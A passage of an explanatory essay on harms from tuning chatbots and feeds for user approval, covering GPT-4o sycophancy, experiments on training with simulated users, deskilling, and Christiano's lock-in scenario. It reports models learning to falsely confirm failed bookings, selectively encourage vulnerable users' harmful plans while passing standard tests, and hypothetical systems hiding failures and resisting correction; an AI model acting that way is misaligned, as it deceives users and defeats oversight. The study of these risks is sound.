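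Allan Brooks was one of the people affected after the withdrawal. In May 2025 he came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He found that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions for nearly a month. When he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages.

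Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, because some of its 800 million weekly users would have had one anyway. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the same estimate for the spring, nobody can tell how much the sycophantic versions increased the rate of these signs.

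The episode is mixed evidence that such harm appears late. People noticed the extreme flattery within days, but a milder form lasted for months in a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' ratings. They used other language models instead of real people to play the users and rate the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the ones with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them.

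Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book trips with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failures. The trained model falsely confirmed bookings or tried to talk users out of travelling. In another, users wanted support for plans such as taking drugs again, and the model learned to encourage those plans. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme.

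The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward bad advice. These users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise such users and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

A company could easily miss harm to a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these users account for 2% of a chatbot's conversations, and that the chatbot gives harmful encouragement in 90% of those conversations and in none of the others. Then 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, and a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 16% chance of finding none. If approval among the vulnerable users rises from 40% to 90%, average approval rises by one percentage point, and an A/B test based on ratings would show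 the change as an improvement.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

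These results show that the mechanism can work, but they don't show how common it is in commercial chatbots. The trained model was small, its ratings came from programs, and the hints about vulnerable users were fairly explicit. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users felt good after taking harmful advice and rated the chatbot highly, was unrealistic. Companies also combine user ratings with many other signals. But the argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which is a modest assumption.

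### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Some evidence about real users comes from Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations without the researchers reading them. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The 2026 study looked for conversations in which the chatbot could reduce a person's autonomy by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf or taking over personal decisions. For example, some users asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

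Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It usually arose because Claude confirmed what users already believed, such as that their family or the government was persecuting them, and seldom because Claude invented a falsehood.

To see whether users liked such interactions, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that seemed contrary to their values. Many of these users expressed regret, and some wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Low ratings can therefore help a developer find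 harm that users recognise, but tuning a chatbot on ratings may reinforce behaviour whose harm users don't notice.

These ratings don't prove that training on them would make Claude worse. People choose which conversations to rate, and someone who asks for a ready-made message may be pleased to get one. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into harmful answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of harmful answers. This is more reassuring than the simulated experiments, because selection by a reward model with broader aims did not make harmful answers much more common, although it also did little to reduce them.

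### Harm from use and harm from optimisation

A chatbot can make people worse off simply because they use it, or because its developer tuned it for approval. Suppose a woman's loneliness score would be 50 without a chatbot, 52 with a plain one and 53 with one tuned to please her. Taking the tuned chatbot away in an experiment would show a 3-point difference, but better tuning could remove only 1 of those points. To measure that one point, researchers have to compare people who use chatbots that behave differently.

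OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that talking to the chatbot by voice made no difference, and that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers concluded that the behaviour of both the model and the user can affect well-being.

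Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They paid the participants and used a browser extension to block 36 such services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which means a random member of that group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and worked about as long as before. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

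Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This does not show that the effect had grown, because only 442 people answered the later survey and the researchers analysed it differently. Another weakness is that 26% of the one-day group had left the study by the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

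This is evidence of harm from use. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An honest assistant that never flattered anyone would replace those conversations too. The finding also does not cover every kind of use. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and others that found AI companions, which people use specifically for company, reduce loneliness.

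Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to measuring harm from optimisation. Their study had 1,364 participants. For three weeks, some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to affirm their views or to stay neutral. Others had a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem disappointing.

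In a separate test, 500 people talked to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that picked the most popular version would therefore have picked the one that lowered satisfaction in the longer study. This is the most direct evidence that tuning for approval can harm users, but the researchers produced the flattery with written instructions rather than by training on ratings. They had also planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, and the difference in satisfaction was small.

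In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to vary how strongly it tried to befriend its users, from cold to warm. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have disappeared after about eleven more conversations.

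Meanwhile, people using the warm versions became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Of all participants, 23% wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. The warm versions neither improved nor worsened emotional and social health compared with the cold ones, so the experiment does not show that warmth harmed people's lives. But it suggests a problem with relying on ratings of a single conversation, which overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. Counting return visits might not solve this, since people may keep returning to something they enjoy less. The experiment could not test that possibility because participants had agreed to attend every session.

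These trials all lasted between two weeks and about a month, but many people have used chatbots for years. At Pandora, the effect of extra advertisements on listening took more than a year to level off. Nobody knows whether the effects of chatbots grow in the same way or fade as people adjust. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, though early adopters may differ in many other ways.

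A developer could measure how flattery affects users' lives by randomly assigning some consenting adults to a less flattering version for a year, then asking both groups about their lives rather than about individual answers. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect on loneliness, would take about 31,000 completed questionnaires in each group by the formula for retention tests, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

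## What makes such harm hard to reverse

A trial like that would measure how flattery affects people while it continues. To learn whether they recover, the developer would also have to stop the flattery for some of them and keep measuring. Few companies have done this with any product, so most of the evidence on reversal comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Some of that evidence concerns firms' results, although the goal here is mainly people's welfare.

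### A test of reversibility

Researchers can test how reversible a harm is by withdrawing the optimised product and measuring how much of the harm remains, how long it lasts, and what it takes to remove the rest. They would randomly assign people to three groups, one that never gets the product, one that keeps it, and one that uses it for a while and then loses it. Suppose that well-being out of 100 averages 70 in the group that never had the product and 62 in the group that keeps it. A month after the withdrawal, it averages 66 in the group that lost it. The full harm is 8 points, and half of it remains. If that group has reached 69 after a year, an eighth remains. Without the group that never had the product, researchers could judge recovery only by comparing people with their own past, and other things in their lives will have changed too.

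Some harm is irreversible, such as a death. Some is difficult to reverse because people need time, money or retraining to recover. Some could be reversed quickly and cheaply, but nobody able to reverse it wants to. For example, the harm from a new ranking could last for decades if the old one earned 5% less, even if engineers could restore the old one in an afternoon and users would recover within a month. *Lock-in* means a state that persists although many people would prefer to leave it and could once have done so. It can result from the difficulty of reversal or from a lack of will, and better technology helps only with the difficulty.

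Microsoft's experience with Bing came close to this test. One effect faded in about three weeks, but another had not fully disappeared after three months.

### Habits, lost skills and attachment

There is good experimental evidence for the role of habit. In the "digital addiction" experiment, researchers paid people to use social media less for three weeks, and they still used it less after the payments stopped. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief on the experiment, puts the payment at $2.50 for each hour of reduced use. Someone who cut an hour a day would have earned about $50 in all, which is a cheap way to weaken a habit. But the researchers tracked people for only six weeks afterwards, and the apps that had encouraged the habit were still on their phones.

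The harm also differs greatly between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add an average of 48 minutes of use a day, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

Developers who tune an assistant for how well people do with its help risk eroding those people's skills, because that measure leaves out how well they do alone. The most discussed case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. After clinics in Poland started using AI to spot these growths, the share of examinations without AI in which experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Budzyń et al., 2025). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns that a before-and-after comparison like this can't establish how large or lasting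 the effect is.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study did not test what happens when doctors lose it, but a Norwegian trial did. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

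| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. This result is the best evidence so far that such skill loss reverses, but it is not strong. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

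Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Aviation has a longer record of this problem. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at noticing what is happening, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

Using a chatbot can also worsen people's unaided performance within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some participants use a chatbot, and then removed it without warning. In the larger of two experiments, participants given the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who worked alone. Those who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%,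 and those who had asked for hints 76%, though participants chose for themselves how to use it. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the gap may have closed by the next day.

A lost skill does the most damage when the AI tool that compensates for it is removed, which makes the tool harder to remove. Suppose doctors at a clinic find growths in 30% of examinations with AI. If their unaided rate is still 28.4%, switching the AI off lowers the detection rate by 1.6 percentage points. If their unaided rate has fallen to 22.4%, switching it off lowers the detection rate by 7.6 points, at least until they regain the skill.

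Changing or withdrawing an AI system can itself hurt users who have become attached to it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users of Replika, an AI companion app, felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In February 2023 the company removed the companions' erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about this change and about OpenAI's move to the less flattering GPT-5. Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Of the posts that expressed a loss of attachment, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the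 ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

People who post on such forums are probably more attached than most users, and a 30-day window doesn't show how long the grief lasted. Still, these reactions give a company a humane reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep a product that may be doing harm. Moving to a competitor doesn't always help users either. In a study of protests against the withdrawal of GPT-4o, covered in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, many users felt that their companion could not exist on another service, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

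*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending users' relationships with companion chatbots is often essential, and that the harm comes from ending them abruptly. The paper describes the companion service Character.AI's ban on minors as a much-needed step, but several users called the ban "absolute hell". No major companion platform has yet built a deliberate ending into its product, so nobody knows how much of this distress a gradual ending would prevent.

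### A trap that people can leave only together

Even someone with no habit of using a platform and no attachment to it may be unable to leave without losing touch with friends. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that measured this among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to give it up. The researchers told students that they would carry out the joint deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of a university, so the answers could have real consequences.

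Active users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. If a world in which nobody at the university uses the app counts as zero, the average user's position over four weeks is as follows:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone goes on using it | −$24 | −$6 |
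| The student leaves and the others stay | −$79 | −$53 |

The last row adds the loss from leaving alone to the loss the student already bears. Each student does better by staying, although students would be better off on average if they all left together. This could happen even to people with perfect self-control. It may also help explain why Facebook users wanted about $100 to leave for a month while their friends stayed, yet felt slightly better without it.

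Users disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for a joint exit, so many others would have lost by it. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. TikTok therefore looks like the worse trap on the first measure, and Instagram on the second. Bursztyn and colleagues note that only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. A general dislike of technology companies or phones doesn't seem to explain the results, because students highly valued the existence of map apps.

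This trap comes from the platform's existence and would remain if its feed were chronological, but tuning the platform can make it worse. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that among users who wanted a joint exit, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A feature that makes being away more uncomfortable will raise daily use, so an A/B test will favour it without measuring the harm to people who have already left.

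### Organisations built around the metric

Organisations can adapt to a metric so thoroughly that they find it hard to abandon. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, American police departments' system for tracking crime and police activity. The figures influenced officers' promotion and pay, and officers improved the figures by under-reporting crime. In New York one year, reported crime was down by 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Even if a department stopped using the figures, it would still have the commanders who were promoted because of them.

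Publishers face a similar problem. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, some political parties made their posts mostly negative. Two years of such posts will have attracted followers who like them, and those followers stay when the ranking changes again. No published study seems to have measured whether the parties returned to their earlier tone once Facebook reduced the reward for negative posts.

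Revenue is a simpler obstacle. At the music service Pandora, one extra advertisement an hour would have raised advertising revenue by roughly 25%, despite the lost listening. A service that had added it would lose about a fifth of its advertising revenue by removing it. Removing it would be technically easy and listeners would probably welcome it, but the company would have little reason to do so.

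A company can also lose the ability to measure a ranking's effects. Once every user has had the ranking for years, there is no one left to compare them with who hasn't. Researchers can still take the ranking away from some people, but if nothing changes, they can't tell whether it never had an effect or its effect has lasted. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had this problem. Replacing the usual feed with a chronological one left political attitudes unchanged, but the participants had already used the algorithmic feed.

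### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers could get around this problem on X because it let users choose their feed. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants in 2023, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. They randomly assigned people from both groups to one feed or the other, so they could test separately the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

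| | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those who kept their feed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative shift in opinions on policy and news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

If the algorithm's influence had ended when it was switched off, opinions should have moved by about −0.12. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the actual change, so the experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal but did not find one. The same kind of persistence could affect harmful changes, though a shift to the right is not in itself a harm.

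Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people newly switched to the algorithm would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. This explanation would also fit an earlier finding that leaving Facebook altogether in 2018 reduced political polarisation, because people who leave lose both the ranking and the accounts they follow.

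The data support the first two steps of this explanation, that the algorithm changes whom people follow and that this changes their chronological feed. They do not show that the followed accounts keep opinions from moving back. The evidence on feeds is also limited, since only 599 participants recorded what they saw at the end.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two experiments involved different people, who had chosen different feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it. Many in the chronological group had also probably used the algorithm before, since they had to change the default to get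 their feed. The study is good evidence that switching an algorithm off need not undo its effects within seven weeks. A more direct test would assign new users to the algorithm and then take it away from half of them.

### Clarke's five routes to lock-in

Clarke discussed a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually come to run much of society. Clarke asked what would stop people from correcting course and proposed five routes to lock-in. The last column of the table below compares each route with the evidence from feeds and chatbots.

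| Route | Clarke's precedents | Evidence from feeds and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action: anyone who stops alone falls behind | Climate change, farming, New Zealand | Good for users, mixed for companies |
| Regulatory capture: those who profit block new rules | Climate change | Heavy lobbying, but also large penalties |
| Ambiguity: people can't agree whether there is a problem | Climate change, New Zealand | Strong |
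| Dependency: society can't manage without the systems | Farming | Weak so far |
| Opposition: the systems work against correction | New Zealand | None in the cases of harm from tuning |

In the farming example, early farmers arguably had worse health than hunter-gatherers, because of epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, though scholars dispute this. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably lost the skills to forage.

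In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for goods such as guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars of the period, but together the tribes lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and they later responded to Māori resistance with confiscation and war. Competition between companies, lobbying and doubts about the science delayed action on climate change, but the lasting damage in that case is physical.

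Clarke calls these precedents "far from decisive" and suggests looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. That would be a useful check, because in all three examples correction came late or never.

The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok together clearly face a collective action problem. It is less clear that competing companies do. OpenAI's managers worried about rivals after launching the safer GPT-5, but most large platforms accept some loss of engagement to improve quality, apparently without having agreed to.

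Clarke cites Facebook's $17 million of lobbying in the United States in 2019 as evidence of regulatory capture. This spending shows that the company tried to influence the rules, but not that it succeeded. Lobbying also did not prevent the costly settlement between Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the states in 2026.

Of the proposed reasons such harm is hard to reverse, ambiguity about whether a system is harmful has the most support. Clicks are far easier to measure than well-being, so defenders of a system optimised for clicks can cite clear figures, while critics often can't. Even Clarke's example of a collective action problem is ambiguous. Clarke argues that police departments keep using biased algorithms to predict crime because any department that stopped would do worse on its targets. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people might,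 on reflection, prefer lower crime with algorithmic bias to higher crime with only human bias.

Clarke illustrates dependency with electricity, which people would be very unlikely to give up even if research showed that it would make the future worse. Most individual users do not yet depend on AI assistants that heavily. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks worked about as long as before. But two weeks is short, and an employer that has stopped training people to do the work would find giving up AI much harder than those users did.

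AI systems might make harm harder to reverse by making every indicator look so good that people stop noticing problems, or by resisting attempts to change their objectives. With Facebook's ranking and GPT-4o, the resistance came from users and from managers who did not want to lose engagement. Neither system did anything to stop engineers from replacing it.

Clarke expects collective action problems, capture and ambiguity mainly to delay a correction, but thinks dependency and opposition could make the problem permanent. Shah also sees dependency and opposition as the main reasons to expect lock-in. Today's feeds and chatbots are therefore good evidence that correction can be delayed, but very little evidence that the problem could become permanent.

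### Reversals and how long they took

Companies have taken from days to years to reverse harmful changes. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o within about five days, but the milder version it restored stayed the default for a little over three months. About two years after its 2018 change, Facebook began to reduce its boost for posts likely to spread, at first only for political and health content. Google took two years to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

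The speed of reversal seems to have depended on how visible the harm was and what else the company would lose. Anyone could see the absurd flattery, and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing the update, though it would have lost other improvements by going back further. At Facebook, the data scientists who saw a problem had to argue their case while the metric was improving.

Regulators can also bring about change quickly, even when the legal process is slow. Italy fined Replika's parent company €5 million only in 2025, Boles reports, but the role-play feature had gone long before. Rules can also limit use for everyone at once, which individual users can't do. A teenager who logs off alone misses what friends are saying, but there is less to miss if a daily limit applies to all of them. Meta's settlement with the states could work this way, though its limits cover only Meta's own platforms unless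 competitors accept similar terms.

For most of these reversals, the public record shows when the product changed but not whether its users or publishers recovered. A company could measure how much users recover by withdrawing a harmful change from a random half of them a few months before the rest, and comparing both halves with a holdout group that never had it. The delay would prolong the harm for the other half, so the test would be hard to justify unless the harm was minor, such as wasted time.

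## The argument that stronger AI makes the divergence permanent

Every correction so far, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its most flattering model, has depended on people who could see that something was wrong and had the power to change it. In the online post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argues that stronger AI could gradually remove both conditions. Part I concerns systems that pursue easily measured goals, which could put at risk people's welfare and their ability to decide what becomes of their society. Part II concerns systems that seek influence.

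Part I of Christiano's argument has six steps, though he doesn't number them. In the table, "documented" means that real cases or experiments support the premise, "partly documented" means that they support it only for some products or in a weaker form, and "conjectural" means that it rests on argument alone.

| | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easily measured goals are easier to pursue than other goals | Documented |
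| 2 | Machine learning widens this gap | Partly documented |
| 3 | Society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue proxies | Partly documented |
| 4 | Under stronger optimisation, the proxies come apart from the goals | Partly documented |
| 5 | Correcting the proxies becomes too hard for people, so it comes to depend on proxies too | Conjectural |
| 6 | People lose the ability to steer society and can't get it back | Conjectural |

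In Christiano's first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Nobody can use the same trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. The post also contrasts raising someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime.

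In a hypothetical city with 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Preventing 100 burglaries would reduce the recorded figure to 540. A longer reporting form that discouraged victims, so that only 50% reported, would reduce it to 500 and cost almost nothing. A system that tries many policies and keeps whichever lowers the recorded figure most will choose the longer form.

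In Christiano's scenario, automated law enforcement eventually makes people feel safe by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to change the world pay advisers who manipulate them into believing they have changed it.

### Does machine learning widen the gap?

Few people dispute that measurable goals are easier to pursue. Platforms rely on two-week tests, for example, and police forces managed by numbers behave similarly. In Laurel Eckhouse's model of policing, even officers who want to serve the public may turn to work that doesn't serve it, because their managers monitor them with metrics.

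Tobias Baumann objected in a comment on Christiano's post that this is a perennial problem, which AI might make better or worse. He argued that organisations have always favoured what they can count, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which requires some measure of what works. He agreed that AI in general need not have this limitation and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

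Another limitation of machine learning is that it needs a lot of data, so it should help less with macroeconomics, where a country has at most a few hundred figures for its national income, than with predicting what a shopper will buy next. A sceptic can ask why the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals deserves more worry than the gap between subjects with a lot of data and those with little. One answer is that better methods may overcome a shortage of data, whereas training a system to raise a number doesn't push it towards anything the number leaves out, however capable it becomes.

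Precedent supports the sceptics. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best combination of quantities within fixed limits. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he settled for a common-sense diet. People have generally treated new optimisation methods the same way, trying them widely and dropping them where the answers were useless. Firms and governments have also pursued more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and most people's lives have improved.

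But Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, and they were obviously absurd. A feed shows people its selections before anyone has checked them, and its mistakes are subtler. Christiano is also describing an economy run largely by AI systems, which has no precedent. This is a fair reply, but it means that history can't support the argument either.

When Christiano wrote the post, sceptics could add that machine learning was already widely used and nothing of the kind had happened. That objection is weaker now, because training on users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o flattering, and the same kind of training has produced worse behaviour in simulated experiments. But the evidence on whether stronger systems widen the gap is mixed. When Gao and colleagues optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, the gap did not widen, and larger proxies gave better results. Whether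 the gap grows therefore depends on whether the measures improve as fast as the systems optimising them.

### Delegation and its costs

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Christiano explained why people might find it hard to take back decisions they had delegated to AI. He compared a misaligned AI system to a bad employee, who is only a nuisance alone, and imagined a world with ten of them for every human. People might want to stop delegating to these systems but find no alternative nearly as efficient. They might also be unsure whether things were going badly until the systems controlled the means people could have used to replace them. Christiano usually pictures a very rich man who gives his subordinates instructions, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

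The examples in Christiano's post concern policing, legislation and investment, where the people in charge can still overrule a system's recommendations, although feeds already decide much of what people read and chatbots advise them about their jobs and relationships. Delegating decisions to AI is also not harmful in itself. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that refusing to delegate to AI systems that really shared people's aims could be a grave mistake, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

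The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which is that the large economic literature on delegation contains nothing like Christiano's scenario. In this literature, a *principal* pays an *agent* to act for them. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn something extra, called an *agency rent*, and the principal may get less than they wanted. Economists typically find that these losses are modest, even though they usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent can be.

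Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10 of it, keeping 90. If a more capable agent produces 1,000 and the loss is still 10%, the principal keeps 900. The principal would be worse off than before only if the loss exceeded 91%. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspects the opposite.

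Christiano replied that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and their share of wealth could then grow if they saved more of their income than people do. In the example, suppose the systems save all of the 100 they gain each year, while people save 5% of their 900, or 45. The systems would then own 69% of each year's new savings, even though people have ten times as much as before. Christiano compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would lose their share of influence over the future, but they would be worse off in absolute terms only if they had to fight the systems or compete with them for scarce resources.

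Hanson and Christiano disagree less than it seems. Hanson accepts that useful AI systems might save and eventually control most capital. He calls this a well-known concern but didn't think it was Christiano's. His reading was reasonable, because Christiano's post predicts that companies will turn to extortion and theft.

Christiano's answer makes the argument easier to defend but changes the harm it describes. People who are ten times richer but have less influence have lost something compared with the best attainable future, though perhaps nothing compared with today. Neth draws this distinction between two kinds of loss from optimising a proxy. Whether people's smaller share of influence harms their welfare depends on how much they care about controlling the distant future.

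Existing economic models may also be a poor guide to AI. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract, and they rarely make the agent much cleverer than the principal. If a company tells a system to raise profits without knowing that it could do so by deceiving regulators, the modest losses in standard models are no reassurance. Hanson replies that critics could say the same of any theory, and that those who think AI is different should build models to show it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2026) applies principal-agent theory and the law of agency to AI agents, and regards the risks as tremendous. The theory can therefore help describe the problem, but it doesn't settle how large the problem is.

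### Could people still correct the proxies?

Christiano expects that for a while people will be able to notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and forbid the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, he thinks correcting proxies will become too difficult for human reasoning and will itself require trial and error, guided by another easily measured proxy.

Donald Hobson, another commenter on the post, doubts that systems which learn by trial and error would get that far. If a system designed to reduce crime made the reporting forms longer, people would quickly realise what it was doing. Engineers would have to patch it many times before it found a method that nobody noticed. This is reassuring about early mistakes, but patching removes only the tricks that people can recognise and leaves the others in place.

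How much this matters depends on how well people recognise tricks. Suppose a system finds 100 ways to lower recorded crime, 20 that prevent crime and 80 that only hide it, and reviewers reject every hiding method they recognise.

| Hiding methods that reviewers recognise | Hiding methods left | Share of the remaining methods that hide crime |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 29% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 4% |

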